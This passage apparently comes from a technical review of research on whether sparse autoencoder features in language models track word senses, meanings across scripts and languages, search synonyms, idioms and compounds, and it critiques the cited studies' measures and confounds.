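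Another limitation is that most of their experiments used SAEs trained on text from the Word-in-Context benchmark itself. When they trained on general web text instead, recall rose and precision fell at all three widths they tried. These SAEs gave a word the same top feature more often, including when its meaning differed. Sparsity helped in a separate comparison, where an otherwise similar autoencoder without the sparsity penalty scored worse on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

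### Looking at all the active features

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) took 407 nouns and verbs from the sense-labelled corpus SemCor and chose two clearly different senses of each, with an average of about ten sentences per sense. For every feature that was regularly active on a word, they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the feature's average values for the two senses divided by the typical spread within a sense. They called a feature sense-blind if it was active for both senses and d was below 0.5.

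The table gives the share of active features that were sense-blind in two public SAEs for GPT-2:

| Layer | 32,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% |
| 5 | 24% | 26% |
| 8 | 18% | 22% |
| 11 | 29% | 26% |

For SAEs on Pythia 410M, the share ranged from 19 to 36 percent. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed the result, which fits the plateau in PS-Eval's accuracy.

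Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that SAEs don't solve the problem of shared word forms, but in their data most features active on a word are not sense-blind. In layer 8, the smaller SAE had about 19 regularly active features per word, and fewer than 3 of them were sense-blind. However, a feature can fall outside this category because it responds to the topic or grammar of the sentences rather than to the word's sense. With only ten sentences per sense, a feature that ignores the sense would also show a d above 0.5 about a quarter of the time, so the real share of sense-blind features is probably higher.

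A sense-blind feature isn't necessarily a token feature. Ait Hou and Hwa highlight a layer 8 feature that was sense-blind for 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and describe it as encoding word form. But it was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word and probably tracks something much more general. Its public label, which mentions intensifying adjectives and adverbs, is wrong for a feature active this often.

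Changing the training objective can separate some senses that an ordinary SAE mixes. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature for Gemma 2 9B that is active both on "cookies" in recipes and on the cookies that websites store in a browser. An SAE trained with an extra penalty on features that can be broken down into others had separate features for the two senses. The penalty also separated "flash" meaning a sudden event from "Flash" the Adobe software. These are selected examples, and the senses in each pair differ sharply in topic.

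### Separating classes and topics

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, considered how a feature's activation values are distributed as well as whether it is active. For example, a feature that is weakly active on nouns and strongly active on verbs still separates the two. They tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on parts of speech, types of named entity, emotions and two collections of texts sorted by topic.

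They first listed the 80 features with the highest average activity for each class and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the lists, which is the number of features that appear in every list divided by the number that appear in at least one. With four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent for the individual numbers in the original activations and 18 percent for an SAE with about 16,000 features. It was lower still for a larger SAE.

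Their main measure, the concept separability score, uses the full distributions. For a feature and k classes it is

D = √([H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k)

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the feature's values in class i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the values are distributed identically in every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The overall score is the average over all features. For parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.34 for the original activations, 0.54 for the smaller SAE and 0.60 for one with about 65,000 features. The corresponding scores for news topics were 0.37, 0.65 and 0.71.

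Some of this improvement may come from sparsity alone. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever a feature is active in only one class, which can easily happen by chance if the feature is rare. With four equally common classes, a feature unrelated to class that is active on only two tokens has a one in four chance of a perfect score. Larger SAEs tend to have more rare features. Features that track a single token also score well, since a feature for "told" is active only on a verb.

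Fereidouni and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence from an intervention. They suppressed feature values typical of one class and measured how much more the model's accuracy fell on that class than on the others. For parts of speech, the difference was 0.22 when they intervened on the original activations and between 0.22 and 0.38 with each of four SAEs. SAE features can therefore sometimes make an intervention more selective.

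None of this tests word senses directly. The part-of-speech data came from a collection built for identifying word senses, but the study used only the grammatical classes. A feature that separates sports news from business news could help distinguish two senses of "tie" without tracking either.

### One French word over 125 years

Training an SAE on a single word also rules out differences between words. In *Disentangling language change*, Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025) did this with the French word "indigène", which can describe native plants but was also a legal category for colonised people. They collected 210,305 sentences from books published between 1825 and 1950, ran them through CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and averaged the activations for the tokens of "indigène" or its plural in each sentence. They then trained TopK SAEs on these vectors. The SAE with the most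 interpretable features had 4,096 features, with 8 active per sentence.

Every vector represents the word "indigène", so the features have to reflect differences in how writers used it. Features labelled as being about native plants became less frequent after 1875, while those about colonial administration and law became more frequent. This matches the history of the *Code de l'indigénat*, a set of laws that took shape from 1881 and imposed a separate legal status on colonial subjects.

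One feature responded to the phrase "question indigène", a term from colonial debates. It also responded to "problème indigène" and to instances of the original phrase in which a scanning error had split the word "question", so it depends on more than an exact string. Another feature responded to discussions of sugar from French beets, which writers called "indigène" to distinguish it from imported sugar. The researchers hadn't known about this use of the word.

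The features often describe topics more than dictionary senses. The sugar feature is an example, since "indigène" means much the same for domestic sugar as for native plants. Similarly, a feature for priests in Chinese Catholic missions identifies whom a passage is about, but the word need not have a separate sense there.

The labels are also uncertain. Matthews and colleagues classified 281 of the 4,096 features, about 7 percent, as highly interpretable. They tested each label on six sentences, three that activated the feature and three that did not. A model that guessed at random would get all six right for about 64 of the 4,096 features, so some of the 281 may have passed by luck, though probably not most of them. Several separate plant features also show the same decline.

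Grammar is a more serious confound. "Indigène" can be an adjective, as in "plantes indigènes", or a noun, as in "les indigènes". The noun almost always refers to people, so a shift from plants to people may partly be a shift from adjective to noun. Matthews and colleagues recognised that separating adjectives from nouns would be valuable, but poor scans, the size of the collection and the uneven number of sentences per period made automatic tagging difficult.

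### Grammatical class as a rival explanation

SAE features carry a good deal of information about grammatical class. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify each part of speech from the features of an SAE on layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. The SAE had 131,072 features, and the corpus had about 252,000 English tokens, each labelled with one of 17 parts of speech.

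No single feature corresponded to a part of speech, so for each part of speech Bondielli and colleagues looked for a small group of features such that 95 percent of its tokens activated at least one feature in the group. The groups contained 498 features in total, and a classifier that used only these was right about 88 percent of the time, roughly as often as one that used all the features.

When two uses of a word differ in both meaning and grammar, a feature that separates them may be responding to the grammar. For example, a feature active on "a drink" but not on "to drink" may respond to nouns. Grammar could also explain the direction for "left" that Yun and colleagues found in BERT.

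However, the groups overlapped, and 12 percent of the 498 features belonged to more than one. Verb features were often active on nouns with the same form, including "drink". Bondielli and colleagues concluded that the features depend partly on the word itself and its position, as well as on its grammatical function.

The researchers' comparison with other probes supports this. A classifier using the vectors at the bottom of the model, which contain no information about context, was also right 88 percent of the time. Most words usually belong to one class, so knowing the word is often enough. A classifier using the activations at layer 30 was right 92 percent of the time. When the researchers gave each word a random class, a probe's accuracy fell to 54 percent, so word identity did not explain everything. But the overall figures are weak evidence about ambiguous words. A test limited to words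 such as "drink" would show more clearly how well the features use context to determine grammatical class.

This problem affects PS-Eval less, because each Word-in-Context pair contains either two nouns or two verbs. Ait Hou and Hwa likewise compared noun senses with noun senses and verb senses with verb senses. The results for "indigène" and "left" depend most on grammar.

### What the original activations contain

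An SAE can separate senses only if the activations it reconstructs contain information about them. Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, measured this in BERT and three related model families without training them for the task. For each sense of a word, they averaged the model's activations for that word across sentences labelled with that sense. For a new sentence, they chose the sense whose average was closest in direction to the word's activation. They compared only senses with the same part of speech, so grammatical class couldn't explain the result.

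The best model, DeBERTa-v3, reached an F-score of 71 percent on SemCor and 90 percent on examples from the Oxford Dictionary of English, which divides words into senses differently. Scores also varied by layer. On SemCor, BERT's score rose from 47 percent in the first layer to 69 percent in the tenth. DeBERTa-v3 did best in its seventh and eighth layers and fell to 55 percent in the last, so an SAE trained on an unsuitable layer may have much less information about word senses.

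These scores aren't directly comparable with PS-Eval's, because the tasks differ and these models can read the words on both sides of the target. Ait Hou and Hwa tested GPT-2 itself by training a classifier on the activity of its MLP neurons. They used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of sentences for 20 words with clearly distinct senses. The classifier identified the right sense 88 percent of the time with all the neurons and 90 percent with the quarter that varied most between senses. It still reached 84 percent with neurons that separate senses poorly on their own, which shows that such neurons can separate them together. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, they also found that a word's two senses produce more similar neuron activity than two synonyms do.

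*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched specialised systems at identifying word senses, and that models could explain words in context with up to 98 percent accuracy. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) notes that models still often misclassify less common senses. Gemma 2 2B is far smaller than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but if even GPT-2's activations separate clear senses, the near-chance result for Gemma's SAE on PS-Eval is probably due more to the SAE or the test than to the model.

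He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, made a direct comparison between sparse features and full activations on newer models. They trained an SAE on the rows of each model's output matrix instead of on activations. Each row is a fixed vector that gives one token its score as the next output, so "bug" has the same row whether it means an insect or a software fault. The SAE writes each row as a sum of features. A feature's contribution to the score for word v is then

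cᵢ = zᵥ,ᵢ (h · dᵢ)

Here zᵥ,ᵢ is the weight of feature i in the word's row, h is the activation that reaches the output matrix, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The weight is constant for a given word, so any difference between contexts comes from the activation. In Qwen3.5 2B, software-related features contributed more to "bug" in a programming context, and insect-related features contributed more in a context about insects.

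He and colleagues then chose the eight features per sense whose contributions best distinguished it in training sentences from CoarseWSD-20. For each new sentence, they predicted the sense whose eight features had the largest total contribution. The table shows the average accuracy across senses, in percent:

| Information used | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
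| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Full activation | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The tests covered all 20 words for the Qwen models and, for R1-Llama, the 13 that are single tokens in its vocabulary. Eight directions per sense retained most of the information in the full activation, though R1-Llama lost more. This shows that a small group of features can identify a sense even if no single feature represents it. It doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would find equally useful features, because these come from output vectors and the senses are easy to distinguish, often differing in topic. Researchers could test an ordinary SAE in the same way, by choosing a few features per sense on some sentences and measuring how well they predict the sense in others.

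## Whether features survive a change of wording, script or language

Whereas PS-Eval and similar tests keep a word fixed and change its meaning, the converse test keeps the meaning fixed and changes the wording, script or language. A feature that tracks a meaning should stay active through these changes, while one that tracks a string should stop activating when the string disappears. Most studies of this kind compare whole sets of features, so their results describe how features behave on average.

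### Counting shared features

The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which Fereidouni and colleagues used to compare lists of features. If A and B are the sets of features that two texts activate, it is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two texts each activate 100 features and share 73 of them. Together they activate 100 + 100 − 73 = 127 different features, so J is 73/127, or about 0.57. This looks low for two sets that share almost three quarters of their features. For sets of this size, a J of 0.47 means about 64 shared features, and a J of 0.28 means about 44.

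Even a Jaccard score of 0.28 is far above chance, because two random sets of 100 features from a dictionary of 65,536 would usually have none in common. But some features are active on almost any text, so real texts share many features, and a score means little without a comparison to unrelated texts.

The Jaccard score also doesn't reflect how active a feature is. In an example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), one feature ranked 128th by activity on a sentence about someone's "favorite color" and 205th on a paraphrase about the "most cherished color". A TopK SAE that keeps 128 features per token would keep this feature on the original but drop it on the paraphrase, so it would count as lost in the Jaccard score.

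### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian is an unusually clean test of whether features survive a change of script, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The word for water is written "voda" or "вода", and a program can convert whole texts from one script to the other without changing the words. But a language model's tokenizer splits the two versions into different tokens.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, built 30 sets of three short sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each existed in English and in both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and compared the active features of SAEs at three or four layers per model. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity for the Serbian sentences:

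| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different script | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase, different script | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated, different script | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

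Averaged over all models, the overlap was 0.58 when only the script changed, 0.47 when both script and wording changed, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Model size had a large effect. In the smallest model, a sentence was hardly more similar to itself in the other script (0.50) than to an unrelated sentence in its own script (0.48). In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21.

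Karne concludes that a change of script matters less than a change of wording. This holds for the three larger models, but the two changes matter about equally in the 1B model, and a change of script matters more in the 270M model.

In the 27B model, the active features of unrelated sentences overlap by 0.21 whether or not the sentences share a script. If many of these features simply responded to Cyrillic letters, two unrelated Cyrillic sentences would overlap by more than 0.21, so few such features can have been active at the position Karne measured.

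A model could also have learned to associate the two versions of a sentence by seeing the same articles in both scripts. Karne replies that a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other would rarely occur together in training, yet their features still overlap much more than those of unrelated sentences.

The comparison holds more than meaning constant, though. A sentence keeps its grammar, word order and topic when its script changes, and a paraphrase usually keeps at least the topic. The unrelated sentences differ in all three. A feature for cooking could therefore contribute to the gap without distinguishing "she burned the soup" from "she served the soup". A stricter control would be a sentence with the same topic and grammar but a different meaning.

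A total also doesn't show whether the right features survive. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model rewrote documents to change one feature at a time. Rewrites aimed at a feature for introductory phrases and transitional clauses changed its activity by only 9 percent on average, but changed the other active features by 26 percent. Either the rewrites left those phrases in place or the label doesn't accurately describe what the feature responds to. Conversely, some features proposed as signs of reasoning stop activating after a paraphrase.

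### The choice of the last token

Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, where the model has processed all the words. Karne reports that this gave more robust results than averaging over all the tokens, but gives no figures for averaging. Karne also doesn't specify whether the sentences end in a full stop. The statement that the two scripts share no tokens would, if taken literally, rule out a shared full stop, but it may refer only to words.

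A shared full stop would raise all the scores. SAEs have features for full stops, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* lists one labelled "period punctuation mark at the end of sentences". Suppose 30 of the 100 features active on each sentence depended only on the full stop. Without them, an overlap of 0.58 would fall to about 0.44 and one of 0.28 to about 0.11. The gap between identical and unrelated sentences would remain, so the shared full stop can't explain it.

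The comparison between script and wording is less reliable. If the sentences end in a full stop, the measurement skips the words, where features for Latin or Cyrillic strings should be most active. If they end in a word, a sentence has the same last word in both scripts, but its paraphrase may end in a different one, which would make a change of wording look more disruptive than it is. A researcher could avoid both problems by comparing the features at each word with those at the same word in the other script.

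### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a program to romanise Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages (rewrite them in Latin letters), then compared features for the native and romanised versions in two Llama and two Gemma 2 models. The overlap was mostly below 0.3, with about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Features for romanised text had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the features less, leaving an overlap of about 0.60.

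These scores don't cover all the active features. Verma and colleagues first selected features associated with particular languages, using a method from Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. For each feature, the method finds the share of tokens that activate it in each language, rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

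H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

A feature active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0, while one equally active in ten languages has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The method keeps features that have low entropy and are active in at least 98 percent of the examples and on at least 10 percent of the tokens in some language. With slightly different settings, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or roughly one in 4,000.

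A feature for rivers would fail these requirements because few texts mention rivers. If it responded to rivers in every language, its entropy would also be too high. A feature for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, could easily pass. The method therefore favours features that are likely to depend on script and excludes most that might track a particular meaning. The results are good evidence that many apparent "Hindi" features are really features for Hindi in its usual script, but much weaker evidence that models organise their representations around script.

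Hard cut-offs can lower the overlap further. Verma and colleagues selected features separately for the native and romanised texts, so a feature active on 11 percent of native tokens and 9 percent of romanised ones would count as lost. A definition can also rule out almost all overlap. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which studies a relative of the SAE, calls a feature specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Under this definition, a feature can be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences come from each.

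### Familiar and unfamiliar spellings

The studies also differ in how often each form of the text appeared in the models' training data. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), a later study that also uses Serbian, points out that both Serbian scripts are in real use. Hindi speakers write in Latin letters online, but the training data probably contained much less romanised Hindi than Hindi in Devanagari, and even less with the exact spellings a conversion program produces.

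Verma and colleagues argue against this explanation because the larger models can translate romanised text into English. They scored the translations by their similarity to a reference. For Llama 3 8B, the score for Russian fell only from 0.75 with the native script to 0.67 with Latin letters, but the score for Hindi fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and the score for Korean from 0.68 to 0.14. The argument is therefore reasonable for Russian, where they report that the overlap stays low, but poor for Korean. Romanisation can also remove information. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so their romanised forms are identical and the romanised text doesn't have quite the same meaning as the original.

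The rarity of romanised text could also affect the SAE rather than the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English weakly represent patterns common to several languages. An SAE trained on little romanised text might likewise fail to connect it with the native script. This can't be the whole explanation, because Verma and colleagues also found low overlap in the model's own neurons.

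The two studies also used different models and SAEs, so comparing their scores can't settle the matter. A researcher could apply both measurements to both languages in one model, with the same SAE and layers. The explanations make different predictions:

| Measurement | If feature selection explains the difference | If familiarity explains it |
|---|---|---|
| All active features, Serbian | High overlap | High overlap |
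| All active features, Hindi | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Language-specific features, Serbian | Low overlap | High overlap |
| Language-specific features, Hindi | Low overlap | Low overlap |

The overlap in the two middle rows would separate the explanations, and it would be intermediate if both were partly right. To isolate familiarity, the researcher could also write Serbian in the Georgian alphabet, which is never used for Serbian but has enough letters for a one-to-one conversion. If the overlap started low and rose after further training of the model and SAE on such text, familiarity would be at least part of the explanation.

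### Synonyms in search engines

Search is another test, because a search engine has to match a query about buying a car with a page about purchasing one. SPLADE, an established search method, represents a document as a weighted list of words from a language model's vocabulary. The list can include related words that the document doesn't contain.

In *From Tokens to Concepts*, Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) replaced this vocabulary with SAE features. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then discarded the decoder and trained the rest on search examples. The resulting system, SAE-SPLADE, found relevant passages about as well as SPLADE.

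To see how its features relate to words, Zong and colleagues processed 10,000 passages with both systems. They counted a word and a feature as a case of synonymy if the feature was active in at least 60 percent of the passages where SPLADE listed the word, but SPLADE listed the word in at most 40 percent of the passages where the feature was active. Such a feature covers the word but also responds to other things. The clearest examples were these:

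| Some of the words that share a feature | Description by Zong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| dish, soup, pepper, sauce, spices | Cuisine |
| fry, pork, oven, microwave, boil | Cooking methods |
| moon, planet, mars, orbit, astronaut | Astronomy |
| breath, respiratory, pneumonia, coughing | Respiration |

Few of these words are synonyms. "Soup" can't replace "pepper" in a sentence, and "pork" is not a cooking method. Like Arora and colleagues' atoms of discourse, these features seem to represent topics. The comparison may overstate how many words a feature covers, because SPLADE could list "sauce" for a passage that mentions only soup.

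Zong and colleagues also looked for words whose meanings activate different features. One feature for "spring" was active in passages about the season, and another in passages about the town of Bonita Springs and mattress box springs. For "bank", four features were active in passages about financial institutions, and a fifth in passages about the Outer Banks (islands off North Carolina) and a performer named Banks.

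Spelling explains these examples at least as well as separate senses do. The features that combine unrelated meanings are active on "Springs", "springs" and "Banks", and the passages for the other features contain "spring", "Bank" and "bank's". A feature for the plural spelling would group the town with the mattress and the islands with the performer. The sentence "Several banks raised their rates" would help test this, because it has the plural spelling but the financial meaning.

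The four features for financial banks are also duplicates. Two features for cooking methods responded to nearly the same words, including "fry", "pork", "oven" and "microwave". Zong and colleagues suggest that the simple TopK design may cause this, or a conflict between the goals of reconstructing activations and finding relevant passages. Like absorption, duplication can make a feature seem to miss a synonym when another feature has responded in its place. Other features, including those for "canada" and "february", each closely matched a single word.

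In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a frozen search model's activations, with the usual reconstruction objective. They treated each of the 32,768 features as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula based on word frequencies. This ranking matched or beat the ordinary scoring of the two models that represent a document as a single vector.

Clavié and colleagues sorted the features into three groups with the help of a language model:

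- About a third were lexical and responded to one word, such as "bridge" or "normal", in any context.
- About 10 percent had a narrow meaning. One responded to "buy", "bought" and "purchase".
- The rest followed a broad topic, such as archaeology or software development.

The feature for "buy" and "purchase" is close to what we'd expect of a sense feature, since the words mean nearly the same thing but are spelled differently. The narrow group also includes a feature that responded to "footballer", "striker" and "player", which aren't synonyms.

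The percentages depend on how the language model applied the categories. The researchers checked 500 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, but they had already seen its answers, which may have influenced them. They also didn't test whether the features activate on new synonyms or stay inactive on other senses of the same words. Search models may have more meaning-based features than ordinary language models because their training rewards matching a question with a differently worded answer. When Clavié and colleagues applied the method to a BERT model without search training, it ranked documents much worse than BM25 did with ordinary words.

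### Features shared across languages

Translation changes nearly every string in a text, so a feature that stays active across unrelated languages probably doesn't depend on spelling alone. Karne compared Serbian with English only on unrelated sentences, with an overlap of 0.19, so that study doesn't measure how much overlap remains when a sentence is translated.

Zong and colleagues measured this with a multilingual version of SAE-SPLADE. They took 2,048 documents, each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and counted the features active in all seven versions. An average of 11.5 features were shared, out of about 163 active in a single version. With SPLADE's ordinary vocabulary, 8.6 entries were shared out of about 180, so the SAE improved on it only slightly. Numbers and names that look the same in several languages may account for some of the overlap in both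 systems.

Surviving all six translations is a strict requirement, however. Zong and colleagues found that about 7 percent of features did so, which is the share we would expect if each feature had a 64 percent chance of surviving each translation, independently of the others. The overlap between any two languages could therefore be much higher than 7 percent.

The layer a researcher examines also matters. In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while language-specific features were more common in the middle to late layers. This fits the common view that models convert different languages into a partly shared form and later convert it back into a particular language. But the analysis included only features active on more than 10 percent of the tokens in at least one language, so the shared ones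 probably track punctuation, grammar or other very common properties. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* also cites earlier work that found features for grammatical concepts shared across very different languages.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested whether a newer model can use content from one language in another. They chose reading questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language but incorrectly in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the same position in the failed one, one layer at a time. This produced the right answer 22 percent of the time at layer 16 and 71 percent of the time at layer 17. Activations from a different question never did much better than chance (25 percent). The pattern was similar in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

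These were multiple-choice questions, so the copied activation may have carried little more than the letter of the answer. A translation experiment avoids this problem. When two source languages were translated into the same target language, copying the layer 17 activation for the same passage improved the translation by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while copying one for a different passage made it 2.4 points worse. The improvement was small, but it depended on the passages having the same content.

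SAE features captured only some of the information in the copied activations. When Qian and Scherrer removed passage-specific features from the copied activation, translations got worse from layer 17 onwards, so those features carry content. The experiment doesn't show whether the same features represent that content in both languages. The features also missed an important signal about the output language. Copying whole activations made Gemma switch to English in 76 to 97 percent of cases, but adding or removing a few hand-picked language features had almost no effect.

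The SAEs for the other two models are too inaccurate to settle the question. Their reconstruction error was 27 to 55 percent of the activation's length for Qwen and 45 to 74 percent for Llama, compared with 4 to 10 percent for Gemma. A feature shared across languages could be missing from these SAEs even if the model represents the meaning the same way in every language.

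## Idioms, compounds and adjective phrases

Some meanings belong to a group of tokens, not to any single token. Meta's Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. "Kick the bucket" consists of whole words, but together they mean "die". An SAE can have a feature for such a meaning only if the model combines information from those tokens somewhere, so this section covers the models first.

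### Token erasure

A model that processes text from left to right often can't identify "Star" as part of "Star Wars" until it reaches "Wars". If it treats the name as a unit, it would most naturally do so at the last token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At every layer, they trained linear probes on the activation for one token to predict that token, one of the three before it, or the next one. At the last token of a name, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both that token and the earlier ones. Accuracy showed no such drop at other tokens, including the earlier ones in the same name. A similar drop occurred at the last token of words that are split into several tokens.

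Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They interpret it as a trace of the model turning arbitrary groups of tokens into units, as if it had its own vocabulary beyond the official list of tokens. The information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. It would be truly erased only if a later layer cancelled the token's starting vector.

They also used the effect to search for such units. Their score for a string of tokens rises when information about the tokens inside it fades between layers 1 and 9, and falls when information about tokens outside it fades. The method found about 1,800 strings for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3 in 500 Wikipedia articles. About 45 percent of Llama 2's strings were split words or names, compared with 5 percent of Llama 3's. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, so it splits fewer words. Its strings included longer phrases such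 as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". The method missed over 98 percent of the split words in the articles, so the strings it found are far from a complete list of what either model treats as a unit.

If the effect is real, researchers should look for phrase features at the last token of a phrase. It would also change how they interpret an inactive token feature. If a feature for "Wars" is inactive at the end of "Star Wars", that might be correct, because the activation might no longer encode the word.

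Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for phrases in a different way. They blanked out two tokens in a text, separately and together, and measured how the model's prediction changed. In simplified form, their measure is

I(A, B) = ‖y − y₋A − y₋B + y₋AB‖ / ‖y‖

Here y is the prediction from the full text, and the subscripts show which tokens are missing. I is zero if removing both "break" and "leg" has the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In BERT, two tokens from the same multiword expression interacted more strongly than other pairs the same distance apart. In GPT-2, this was true mainly when the two tokens were further from each other and from the predicted word. Belonging to the same phrase therefore affects token interactions less consistently in GPT-2, which many of the SAE studies used.

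### How models interpret idioms

An attention module has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. Two studies from 2025 looked for the heads and layers that give an idiom its meaning.

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025), Oh, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A next word like "old" or "sick" fits dying, while "angry" or "mad" fits kicking a container. For each of 245 idioms, they listed 20 words for each reading and added up the probabilities the model gave the words in each list. They then took one model component at a time and replaced its output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idiom sentences.

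Components in the first four layers had the largest effect. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the total probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. Replacements from layer 4 onwards had little effect. Oh and colleagues also identified 20 attention heads whose removal made the figurative words less likely and the literal words more likely, 18 of them in the first four layers.

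Oh and colleagues then did the reverse, copying the output of these heads and of the early MLPs from the idiom sentence into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative total rose by 0.17 on average and the literal total fell by 0.29, while copying random components had almost no effect. The effect varied widely between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative total.

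The literal meaning remains alongside the figurative one. By the middle layers, the activation at "because" represents the figurative reading more strongly, but the prediction also uses a direct path from the idiom's own tokens, which mostly carries the literal reading. An SAE might therefore have active features for both kicking and dying on the same phrase, so active "kick" features would not show that the model had failed to represent the figurative meaning.

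Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B by comparing activations at the last token of short sentences. For example, Gomes compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy". The cosine between the two activations was about 0.6 by layer 4, while altered versions such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below 0.45. Gomes then swapped in activations from the altered sentences, one connection at a time, to find which connections the similarity depended on. Most of the exchange between the idiom's words happened in layers 0 to 2, almost all of it at the last token, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5.

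One attention head in layer 2 played a part in six of the eight idioms. In an attention head, how much one token draws on another depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each token. For "bucket" and "kicked", this head's product was 72. It averaged 66 when "buckets" or "pail" replaced "bucket", but fell to 28 when "booted" or "punched" replaced "kicked". Linguists use the same kind of substitution to test for idioms. By that test, the head distinguishes "kicked" from similar words but barely distinguishes "bucket" from its substitutes, though other heads may do so. Mixed pairs such as "missed" and "bucket" mostly had much lower products, so the head seems to match particular words rather than detect idioms in general.

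Gomes compared each idiom with only one sentence that expressed its meaning. "A piece of cake" might also move closer to "hard" or "fun" because the idiom acts as an adjective. A comparison with "That was hard" would show how much of the similarity comes from the meaning "easy".

Neither study tests SAE features. Gomes mentions comparing the two sentences' SAE features as an alternative to the cosine, but uses only the cosine.

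### Compounds as sums

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested how well six formulas could predict a compound's vector from the vectors of its two parts. They used 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", "hamstring" and "waterfall", and four embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Simply adding the vectors for "book" and "store" worked almost as well as the best formula, a regression fitted to the data. For the three newer models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the cosine between the predicted and real vectors averaged 0.77 for addition and 0.87 for the regression.

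BERT's cosine for simple addition was even higher, at 0.89, but this was less meaningful because random pairs of compounds also had similar vectors in BERT. In the newer models, the cosines for the predictions were clearly higher than those between random pairs.

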